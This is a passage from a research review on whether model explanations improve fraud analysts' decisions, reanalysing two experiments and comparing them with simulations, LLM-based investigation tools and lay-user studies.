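Amarasinghe and colleagues propose addressing this by having analysts work with each type of explanation for a training period, giving them a performance review, and comparing only the decisions they make after that. Practice might remove some of the slowdown, since a familiar display takes less time to read. Whether decisions would also improve is harder to predict, because feedback can teach analysts when to rely on an explanation only if the explanations are more informative in some cases than in others.

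## Why the two experiments gave different results

The results of the two experiments conflict most clearly on the effect of the model score. Adding the score to the transaction data lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The analysts, the merchant and the fraud model were the same in both, so the difference must come from the changed design, the analysts' growing experience or chance.

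### Where the results conflict

The two experiments conflict less over explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest in the second paper. They say the first experiment found "a statistically significant accuracy increase" from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, reporting that experiment, call the gain over the score alone "not statistically significant". In both experiments, no explanation method differed significantly in accuracy from the score alone.

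However, the gain in the first experiment was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy with the three explanation methods pooled was about 7 points higher than with the score alone, and an ordinary test on the inferred counts gives a p-value of about 0.06 before any correction. Jesus and colleagues report no such test. In the second experiment, the pooled difference was practically zero.

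Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that in both experiments analysts were slowest with the data alone, faster with explanations and fastest with the score. The second experiment fits this pattern partly because they added 600 seconds for each escalation. Without that added time, its reviews took about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with TreeInterpreter, compared with 44 with the data alone. In the first experiment, where nobody could escalate, analysts were at least 9 seconds faster with every explanation method than with the data alone.

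### The share of fraud

Half of the transactions in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, so the published accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Recall and the false positive rate are enough to recalculate them. For the first experiment's score arm at 15% fraud:

accuracy = 0.15 × 25.0% + 0.85 × (100% − 19.6%) = 72.1%

The table does the same for every arm that the experiments share, using the inferred counts.

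| Accuracy (%) | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, 15% fraud | Second experiment, 50% fraud | Second experiment, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| Score | 52.7 | 72.1 | 68.7 | 82.2 |
| Score and LIME | 58.5 | 80.5 | 64.9 | 83.2 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.5 | 79.5 | 63.9 | 81.8 |

At 15% fraud, all three explanation arms in the first experiment overtake the data-only arm in accuracy, because their analysts blocked fewer legitimate customers, who now make up most of the sample. The finding that analysts were most accurate with the data alone was therefore partly due to the even mix of fraudulent and legitimate transactions.

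The fraud rate alone does not explain why the two experiments gave opposite results. At 15% fraud, the score lowers accuracy by 5 points in the first experiment and raises it by 6 in the second. At 50% fraud, it still raises accuracy by almost 4 points in the second.

Differences in the share of fraud explain part of the gap. The two experiments' published effects of the score are 16.6 points apart. Correcting for the uneven shares of fraud in the first experiment's data-only and score arms removes about 3.6 points, and adjusting to 15% fraud removes another 2.5, leaving a gap of about 10.5 points.

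Most of the remaining difference comes from the score arm. At 15% fraud, this arm is 10 points lower in the first experiment than in the second, while the first experiment's other four arms are within 3 points of their counterparts. Both disagreements involve the score arm, because it is compared with the data-only arm to measure the effect of the score and with the explanation arms to measure the effect of explanations. If analysts did unusually badly in the 200 score-arm reviews in the first experiment, the score would look harmful and the explanations would look helpful.

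A different measure would not have removed the conflict. If all purchases were worth the same, the first experiment's error rates at 15% fraud would give a percent dollar regret of 11.6% with the data alone and 13.8% with the score. Approving everything would give 13.2%.

### Whether error rates carry over

The recalculation assumes that the analysts would have the same recall and false positive rate whatever the share of fraud. Research on rare targets gives reason to doubt this.

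Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that work showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one sitting. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during ordinary work, but only 12% in the later session, where half the cases showed cancer. The false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the later readings took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

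Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report the same pattern among students who sorted images of blood cells. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. Epping and colleagues name fraud among the rare events that human reviewers might miss for this reason. But the effect may depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors without that expertise became more willing.

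Evans and colleagues say the effect mainly changes how readily people call a doubtful case positive. If the fraud analysts had reacted that way, they would have declined more purchases, both fraudulent and legitimate, in the first experiment, where fraud was common. Instead, they stopped 36% of the frauds with the data alone and 25% with the score, compared with 49% in both arms of the second experiment.

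A change in how readily analysts decline transactions reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the score arm, both kinds were less frequent in the second experiment. Analysts caught 49% of fraud instead of 25%, and wrongly declined 12% of legitimate purchases instead of 20%. They were better at telling fraud from legitimate purchases, which a lower share of fraud would not by itself produce.

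### What the analysts expected

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the even mix may have clashed with the analysts' expectations. People used to 15% fraud would approve too many purchases if half were fraudulent. The decline rates fit this idea. Analysts declined 19% to 25% of purchases in the first experiment, depending on the arm, and 12% to 22% in the second, although fraud was more than three times as common in the first. Neither paper mentions telling the analysts what share to expect.

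Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how common each outcome is. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human judgement, and only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. They add that without this information, results may differ between studies because participants guessed differently about the problem they were meant to solve.

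Wrong expectations could explain why the analysts missed so many frauds throughout the first experiment. It is less clear why these expectations would hurt performance more when analysts could see the score, since the data-only arm had nearly the same mix of transactions.

The resampling may have changed how likely fraud was at a given score. Raising the share of fraud from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud at every score by about 5.7, so a score that normally goes with a 30% chance of fraud would go with a 71% chance. An analyst who read the scores in the usual way would have been too ready to approve transactions. That analyst should also have blocked fewer legitimate customers, but the false positive rate rose from 16% to 20% when analysts saw the score. That rise is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the published results neither support this explanation nor rule it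 out.

Reviewers' expectations can change their behaviour even when the true share of problem cases stays the same. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The radiologists read sets of 30 chest images, 15 of which were abnormal, but the researchers told them to expect 9, 15 or 22. On normal images, they spent 8 to 10 seconds when they expected 9 abnormal images and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. A similar experiment with fraud analysts could separate the effect of their expectations from the effect of the true share of fraud.

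### The option to escalate

The second experiment's accuracy figures count every escalation as a correct decision, which counts from Martin and colleagues confirm for the TreeInterpreter arm. This way of counting cannot have created the gain from the score. The analysts escalated 29 transactions with the data alone and 11 with the score. Even if they had decided all of these themselves, and got all 29 right and all 11 wrong, accuracy would have been 76.6% with the data alone and 80.0% with the score. Without the escalated transactions, accuracy was 75.1% and 81.8%.

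The first experiment had no escalation option, which probably lowered accuracy because the analysts had to guess on some purchases they would normally have passed on. But in the second experiment they escalated more often with the data alone, so forced guesses in the first should have hurt the data-only arm most. That makes the first experiment's poor result with the score harder to explain. The option could also have changed how the analysts approached the purchases they did decide, but the published data cannot show whether it did.

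### Sample size and chance

With 200 transactions in each of the two relevant arms of the first experiment and 500 in the second, the inferred counts give these approximate intervals:

| | Effect of the score on accuracy (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, as published | −11.0 | −19.1 to −2.8 |
| First experiment, at 15% fraud | −4.9 | −12.6 to +2.9 |
| Second experiment, as published | +5.6 | +1.4 to +9.8 |

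Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the published effects. If the score had the same true effect in both experiments, a gap this large would occur about three times in a thousand. At 15% fraud, the evidence against chance is much weaker. The first experiment's interval then includes zero, and a gap of 10.5 points would occur by chance about one time in twenty. A true gain of 2 points would fit both experiments.

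These intervals also treat the three analysts' decisions as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the part of the gap that the fraud rate does not.

### Order and practice

Because both experiments ran the conditions in a fixed order, every comparison between conditions is also a comparison between earlier and later work.

Practice could account for some of the score's benefit in the second experiment, because the analysts had reviewed 500 transactions before they saw it. But practice makes the first experiment harder to explain, because accuracy fell there even as the analysts gained experience. Fatigue could have outweighed practice, or the analysts may have needed time to adjust to the new display. Martin and colleagues mention that the second team may have excluded some "warm-up" transactions, which would have reduced any effect of adjusting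 to the display, but Jesus and colleagues mention no such exclusion.

The analysts had also completed the first experiment before they began the second. With the data alone, they were about 16 seconds faster per transaction in the second experiment, excluding the time added for escalations. That suggests they had become familiar with the set-up, although interruptions may have inflated the time in the first experiment. They may also have learned how to use a score from the review band, but that is hard to learn without finding out which decisions were wrong.

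One way to account for the order of conditions is to estimate the effects of practice and fatigue separately. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people who worked alone before working with a chatbot, then added 3,056 answers from a condition with a second round of solo work. They found that the fixed order had, if anything, slightly understated the benefit of AI. Fraud researchers could do something similar by repeating the data-only condition at the end.

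Other experiments vary the order between people. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) randomly assigned participants in a phishing experiment to work alone first or with the AI first. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) randomised which of two kinds of explanation each participant saw first. With only three analysts, varying the order would balance it less well, but it would still be better than giving everyone the same order.

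### How to separate the causes

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that "seemingly small experimental design choices" can greatly affect results. They point in particular to the fraud rate, the analysts' expectations and the choice of measure. Their advice to match real working conditions is sound whatever caused the reversal, because a merchant needs to know how analysts perform at the actual fraud rate. But they changed several parts of the design at once, and the analysts had gained experience between experiments, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

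Part of the gap comes from the direct effect of the fraud rate on accuracy, and the published figures rule out the way escalations were counted as a cause. The figures are not enough to tell how much of the rest is due to expectations, practice or chance, or whether the option to escalate changed the analysts' other decisions.

The original records could narrow down the possible explanations without a new experiment. Breaking accuracy down by analyst would show whether one person caused the poor result in the first experiment's score arm. Breaking it down by position in the sequence would show whether the analysts improved as they got used to the score or got worse as they tired.

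A new experiment could randomize what the analyst sees for each transaction: the data alone, the data and the score, or the data, the score and an explanation. Practice and fatigue would then affect all three conditions about equally. The stages were fixed to give the analysts time to adapt, but a training period beforehand could do that instead.

The researchers could run this design at both 15% and 50% fraud, and tell the analysts the true share in only some sessions to test the role of expectations. They could also allow escalation in only some sessions. To test the effect of the fraud rate alone, they would need about 700 transactions in each combination of fraud rate and display (data only or score). This would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the score's effect between the two fraud rates at the 0.10 level. At 45 seconds per review, each of three analysts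 would need about 12 hours.

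## Whether the explanations held information analysts could use, 2023 to 2026

Explanations did not improve decisions in the second experiment. This may be because they contained no useful information about fraud that the analysts didn't already have, or because the analysts could not extract the useful information they did contain. The difference matters to a merchant because a better display or more training could fix the second problem but not the first.

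A feature attribution is calculated from the transaction and the model, so it adds no new facts about the purchase. Analysts can still learn from it, because it reflects patterns the model learned from far more transactions than a person could remember. The question is whether those patterns help analysts who can already see the transaction data and the score.

### Random forests in place of analysts

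In 2023, Martin and colleagues used a simulated user evaluation (SimEval) to test whether the explanations held useful information. In SimEval, a machine learning model stands in for the human. They trained random forests to predict whether a purchase was fraudulent from its features, the merchant's model score and one method's explanation. Each forest was trained on 1,000 transactions with known outcomes and tested on the 500 transactions that analysts had reviewed with the same type of explanation. They trained another forest without explanations to compare with the score-only arm. If explanations make a forest more accurate, they contain information that helps predict fraud, whether or not people can use it.

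The forests received the six attributions as numbers. The analysts saw only the order and colour of the features, but they could draw on years of experience.

The table shows percent dollar regret (PDR) with 90% confidence intervals. Lower is better.

| | Fraud model alone (%) | Random forest (%) | Analysts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2 (7.5 to 12.1) | 7.1 (5.4 to 8.7) | 10.0 (8.1 to 11.9) |
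| LIME | 16.4 (9.9 to 22.6) | 10.3 (6.1 to 13.1) | 11.6 (8.7 to 14.5) |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9 (7.8 to 14.2) | 8.1 (5.2 to 10.5) | 9.7 (7.8 to 11.6) |
| Score only | 13.3 (8.2 to 17.2) | 9.7 (4.7 to 12.7) | 9.2 (6.8 to 11.2) |

Martin and colleagues conclude that no explanation method beat the score alone, which matches the result with real analysts. They suggest that a simulation could have led the researchers to look for better methods before using the analysts' time. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the intervals are so wide that the simulation could have missed a substantial benefit. By a rough calculation, the TreeInterpreter forests could be anywhere from 7 points better to 2 points worse than the score-only forests.

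TreeInterpreter is the explainer most likely to have given analysts information they did not use. Its forest had the lowest PDR of all, almost 3 points below that of the analysts who reviewed the same purchases, and the two intervals barely overlap.

However, the TreeInterpreter transactions were also easier. The merchant's fraud model alone had a PDR of 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter set and 13.3% on the score-only set (first column). Compared with the fraud model, the forest cut PDR by 30% with TreeInterpreter, 37% with LIME, 26% with TreeSHAP and 27% with no explanation. By this measure, TreeInterpreter had hardly any advantage over the score alone.

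A fairer test would compare forests with and without explanations on the same 500 purchases, but Martin and colleagues do not report one. They concluded from the lower PDRs that the forests were not simply copying the score. This does not show that the forests used the explanations. The forest without explanations also improved on the fraud model, so the transaction data could account for the whole gain.

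### Fraud that the forests caught and the analysts missed

Martin and colleagues also cross-tabulated the forests' decisions with the analysts' decisions. The table below combines their figures for the three explanation methods and omits the 43 purchases that the analysts escalated.

| | Analysts approved | Analysts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Forest approved | 83 frauds out of 1,103 (8%) | 13 out of 119 (11%) |
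| Forest declined | 54 out of 145 (37%) | 58 out of 88 (66%) |

When the forests and the analysts disagreed about declining a purchase, the forests' decisions were better overall. Declining breaks even when 21% of the declined purchases are fraudulent. The share of fraud was well above that among the purchases that only the forests declined, and well below it among those that only the analysts declined. Across all purchases, the forests caught 55% of the frauds and the analysts stopped 39%, including those they escalated, while each declined about 10% of legitimate purchases.

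The analysts therefore had information that could have improved their decisions, but it was not necessarily in the explanations. The forests also had an advantage because they learned from 1,000 known outcomes, while the analysts received no feedback during the experiment. In addition, the researchers chose the forests' settings from 12 combinations based on how well they did on the test transactions, which would make the forests' results look slightly better than they should.

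### How closely the analysts followed the score

Martin and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model score predicted the analysts' decisions. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen purchase the analysts judged fraudulent had a higher score than a randomly chosen one they did not. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the score predicted their decisions no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 would mean that they had in effect judged every purchase above a certain score fraudulent and no others.

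| AUC for predicting the analysts' decisions | TreeSHAP | TreeInterpreter | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.695 |
| Random forest | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.675 |

This is the closest either experiment comes to a direct measure of reliance. The analysts tended to agree with the score but often went against it, so they were not just copying it.

But an AUC of 0.7 does not show that the score influenced the analysts. They and the fraud model were judging the same transaction data, so a suspicious address could lead both to the same conclusion independently. To test for influence, the AUC should be compared with that of the data-only arm, where the analysts could not see the score. If that were also about 0.7, there would be no sign that analysts relied on the score, and if it were 0.6, seeing the score probably moved their decisions closer to it. Martin and colleagues report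 AUCs only for the three explanation arms, although the original records should be enough to calculate the others.

The forests predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the score did. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how analysts think, and Martin and colleagues caution that SimEvals measure the information in an explanation and do not imitate its reader.

### Explanations without the transaction data

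Martin and colleagues then trained forests on only the score and the explanation.

| | PDR without transaction data (%) | PDR with transaction data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 7.2 (4.9 to 8.9) | 7.1 (5.4 to 8.7) |
| LIME | 15.2 (12.4 to 19.7) | 10.3 (6.1 to 13.1) |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7 (7.6 to 12.0) | 8.1 (5.2 to 10.5) |

With TreeInterpreter, removing the transaction data made almost no difference. With LIME, it made the forest significantly worse, leaving it close to the fraud model's own 16.4%, so the LIME explanations apparently added little to the score. One likely reason is that LIME's explanations were repetitive. In the second experiment, they used only 31 of the model's 112 features, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 104 for TreeInterpreter.

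These results suggest a third possible reason why explanations did not help. TreeInterpreter's six attributions may have held real information about fraud, but most of it was also in the transaction data. The attributions could then replace much of the page without adding anything for an analyst who had already read it.

Martin and colleagues therefore propose showing analysts only the score and the explanation, which might save time, but they did not test this with analysts. The proposal is risky because an analyst would see the explanation as six coloured lines, with no way to check them against the purchase, whereas the forest learned from numerical attributions and 1,000 labelled examples.

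### Whether the explanations listed the right features

An analyst could work from the explanation alone only if it listed features that analysts consider relevant. To check whether the explanations did, Martin and colleagues asked the three analysts to rate the importance of every feature from 0 to 4 for each reason a purchase might look fraudulent or legitimate, such as a suspicious address. The researchers then averaged the ratings of the six features in each explanation.

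| | Fraudulent purchases | Legitimate purchases |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 2.21 | 1.28 |
| LIME | 2.05 | 1.22 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.15 | 1.22 |

For fraudulent purchases, the explanations listed features that the analysts considered moderately important. The differences between methods were small, with overlapping confidence intervals. Scores were lower for legitimate purchases because, according to the analysts, no feature stands out when nothing is wrong. About 85% of the purchases were legitimate, which limits how useful a short list of features can be.

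A score of 2.2 out of 4 is hard to judge without the average rating of six randomly chosen features for comparison. The explanations in the random placebo arm could have provided that average. Without it, the scores do not show that the methods chose features better than chance.

Explanations can also look much the same whether or not an alert is correct. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* describes four models trained on a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Each model was allowed to flag at most 1% of legitimate transactions, and at most 19% of the transactions it flagged were fraudulent. On average, the three largest SHAP values made up about 54% of the total attribution for real frauds and 55% for false alarms.

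That similarity is unsurprising, because a false alarm is a legitimate purchase that the model scored as if it were fraud. But the study compared only how concentrated the attributions were. The two groups could still differ in which features were listed, and the study did not test whether analysts could tell the groups apart.

### Explanations in the analysts' own terms

Feedzai researchers were working on a different kind of explanation before the first experiment was published. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) argue that lists of model features are too technical for fraud analysts. Their system, a neural network called JOEL, uses concepts analysts recognise, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history". It estimates which of 12 concepts apply to a transaction, then uses those estimates to predict fraud.

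Few transactions come with concept labels, so the researchers derived them from the merchant's existing fraud rules. For example, a rule that detects a customer trying several cards in a week implies the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three fraud experts also labelled 1,561 transactions by hand.

JOEL reproduced the rule-based labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84, but its average AUC on the experts' labels was 0.54, close to chance. Further training on 1,000 of the hand-labelled transactions raised this to 0.61. Four concepts stayed below 0.5, including all three that describe a legitimate purchase. JOEL tended to rate these four as less likely when the experts thought they applied, so its explanations could easily mislead an analyst.

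Balayan and colleagues recorded the experts' accuracy without explanations (60% to 64%) to check that the experts were good enough to teach the system. They did not measure accuracy with explanations, and left the effect on users to future work.

*Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of combining rule-based and human labels for 14 concepts. The best approach improved concept prediction by 9% and caught more than five times as much fraud as a network trained only on human-labelled transactions. But that network was trained on only 842 transactions, while the others had about 4.8 million, so the gain in fraud detection comes mostly from the extra data. The study did not measure analysts' decisions either. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions for *DiConStruct* (2024), a later concept-based method,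 and the researchers used them to score the explanations.

Concepts would spare analysts from working out what a technical feature implies, as they must with feature attributions. But concepts are still calculated from the same transaction. If the problem was that explanations repeated what analysts could already see, concepts might save them time without making them more accurate.

### A later experiment that included fraud analysts

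The closest later test with professionals is the 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Five of its 37 participants were fraud analysts, and explanations did not improve accuracy. The researchers randomised the explanations, so practice and fatigue were less of a problem than in the two earlier experiments.

Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, two kinds of lending, income and card fraud. Besides seeing the score and the explanation, participants could look up every feature of the case, compare its value with those in other cases and, for some features, see how often cases with that value had a bad outcome. They therefore had much of the information behind an explanation even when they did not see one.

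The professional analysts took about 12% less time than other participants on a typical case but were not significantly more accurate. Everyone was much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have followed the score, or the cases that were hard for the model may also have been hard for people.

The version of Shapley values used affected how clear people found the explanations. The odds of a "clear" rating were about 50% above average for one version and more than 40% below average for another. Common technical measures of explanation quality did not predict these ratings. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

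The experiment cannot establish whether explanations help professional fraud analysts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues pooled the results across all five datasets and estimated how professionals differed from other participants overall, but not whether explanations affected professionals differently. They published the individual reviews, so other researchers could analyze the fraud cases and the five professionals separately, although the samples would be small.

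### Language models that investigate cases

Since 2025, several research teams have used language models to investigate cases and write up the evidence, not just explain a score. Few have tested how the results affect the people who read them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that only three had evidence from human users.

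Two studies tested how well language models judge borderline cases themselves, and they got opposite results. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans an investigation, writes code to search the transaction records, studies the resulting charts and produces a report. Another language model then reads the report and gives a verdict. The researchers used the system on the 1,500 transactions that a conventional fraud model was least sure about in each of two synthetic datasets. The share of all fraud detected rose from 68% to 74% in one dataset and from 69% to 79% in the other.

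In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 synthetic cases with middling fraud scores, half of them fraudulent. The model could look up the transaction, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It was right in 39 cases, while applying a cut-off to the score gave the right answer in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight cases, and the language model was wrong in six of them, each time with a coherent rationale.

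A six-to-two split could easily be due to chance, and Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model much weaker than the best available in 2026. The systems also had different information. Shuster and colleagues' system could search a cardholder's full history for evidence that the fraud model might have missed, while much of what Sharma's system could look up had already gone into the fraud model's score. This fits the idea that an investigation helps most when it adds new information.

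Neither study tested human analysts. Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert available, so they asked two other language models to rate the evidence. Sharma's results suggest a danger for analysts, who may find a well-written rationale for a wrong verdict more persuasive than six coloured features.

Companies have also given such systems to working investigators. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. It supplements a language model with past cases, risk patterns and innocent explanations for behaviour that looks suspicious. Without this knowledge, a language model misidentified bulk purchases of "Treasure Island" items as speculation in collectibles. Treasure Island is JD.com's own auction service for cheap second-hand and surplus goods. This context is similar to what the fraud analysts asked for after the second experiment.

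In live tests at JD.com, experts accepted 82% of the system's analyses, and the number of cases investigated per day rose almost fivefold. Both figures come from real professional work, but the acceptance rate doesn't show that the analyses were accurate, because experts who trusted the system too readily would also accept most of them.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that used a language model to turn TreeSHAP values into written explanations. The bank was looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Its three analysts had found charts of SHAP values slow to interpret, and they said the written versions reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. The language model chosen for the system scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 test cases. The models the bank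 tried sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

The share of alerts that the analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89% when the new system replaced the bank's old rules. Most or all of that gain could have come from the new detection model, which the bank introduced at the same time as the written explanations. The share also depends on the analysts' own verdicts, so it would rise if a persuasive explanation led them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule. To separate these effects, the bank could randomly show or hide the explanation for each alert and compare the analysts' verdicts with evidence that emerged later, such as police orders to seize funds.

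## How the analysts' results compare with those of students and crowdworkers

Researchers have tested explanations on students and crowdworkers far more often than on professionals, who are scarcer and cost more to recruit. In most studies of students and crowdworkers, as in the second fraud experiment, explanations added little or nothing to accuracy. In some, explanations also led people to accept wrong advice more often, an effect that neither fraud experiment could measure. The analysts' expertise might explain differences between their results and those of lay people, but the lay studies also used different tasks and gave people different kinds of help.

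### Students checking a classifier's alerts

The closest lay counterpart to the fraud experiments is *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank. Its 159 participants had basic knowledge of machine learning. They judged whether alerts, which are cases that a classifier has labelled positive, were correct, much as an analyst decides whether a flagged purchase is fraudulent. They always saw the classifier's confidence score, and for some alerts they also saw a SHAP explanation, so the comparison isolates what the explanation adds to the score.

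In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. A random forest predicted the answers from five features, and TreeSHAP explained the predictions. The students saw ten alerts twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without explanations and 61% with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.35).

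A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They had set the limit at 5 percentage points, and the difference was well within it. Their test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points (90% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). That calculation treats 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from 102 students and only ten alerts.

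The design may have made a small difference more likely. A student who had just settled on an answer might not have bothered to change it when the explanation appeared. The screen also showed only five features, so the explanation could add little that the student had not already read.

In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The averages were 4.74 without explanations and 4.81 with them, which the researchers judged equivalent. However, the explained alerts differed from the unexplained ones. The researchers also dropped two of the five explained alerts because students had found them much easier than the others. Keeping them would have lowered the average effort with explanations.

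The second experiment fixed some of these problems. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about whether pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools would pass mathematics. The data had 13 features. One group saw explanations for the first set of predictions and the other group for the second set, so nobody judged the same prediction twice.

Again, explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, but this experiment was much less precise. If people were right 60% of the time without explanations, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with explanations would run from about 42% to 80%. The data on review time did not fit the assumptions of the statistical model, so Weerts and colleagues drew no conclusion about speed.

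The researchers also tested whether explanations help more when they make sense to people. Before the main experiment, 20 other students said how much each feature value should raise or lower a pupil's chances. The researchers compared these answers with the SHAP values and found no sign that explanations helped more when the two agreed.

### How the students used the explanations

After the first experiment, the students discussed the alerts in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how they could have told correct alerts from false ones. They mentioned the features most often, followed by the confidence score. Explanations rarely changed anyone's initial view, but students took an explanation that seemed sensible as a sign that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the score when it did not. One group noticed that a person's capital gains had lowered the predicted chance of a high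 income, which they found counterintuitive.

Weerts and colleagues worry about this dependence on the score, because confidence scores often do not match the true chance of being right. But the students wrote their reports afterwards, so the reports may not reflect what they did while judging the alerts.

In the second experiment, participants gave their reasons straight after each alert. For five of the 14 alerts, the explanation seemed to draw their attention to a particular feature. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. The researchers picked out these five alerts because the differences were large, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

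They found no alert for which an explanation made people drop a feature they would otherwise have considered. This may help explain why the fraud analysts slowed down, since an explanation that gives people more to think about without letting them skip anything would probably take extra time.

### Crowdworkers with AI recommendations

Two studies from the following years measured how often crowdworkers followed a recommended answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) also used census income data, with eight features. Each person practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each of the 40, they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and chose between the two.

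On their own, the crowdworkers were right about 63% to 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. When they could see the model's confidence, they followed the model more often when that confidence was high. SHAP explanations did not have this effect. Neither kind of information significantly improved accuracy. Only nine people saw explanations, so the study could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

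In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for a larger test. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people. Each condition had about 100 participants, and everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as most important.

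On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a LIME explanation of the recommended answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This average combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, people accepted the AI's answer more often when it was explained, which helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. This happened even though the review tasks paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

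The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on the AI less.

One of the researchers also picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, as a human-made baseline that the fraud experiments lacked. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-picked explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's explanations in the same format, but participants were not significantly more accurate with the hand-picked ones. Better explanations of the same kind might therefore not have helped the fraud analysts either, although highlighting phrases in a review is a very different task from explaining a fraud score.

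### Evidence from 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 publications. Its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants and found that explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Feature attributions, the kind of explanation used in the fraud experiments, improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant.

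Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations over AI advice alone (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was not significant. By contrast, AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice rather than the explanation.

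The meta-analysis contains little evidence about professionals. Haag's list of studies does not consistently record who took part, but many of the tasks need no professional training, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, offensive tweets or rotten strawberries. The clearest exception is a 2024 publication by Gombolay and colleagues, who tested explanations of neurological diagnoses on the general public in one study and on medical participants in another. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy.

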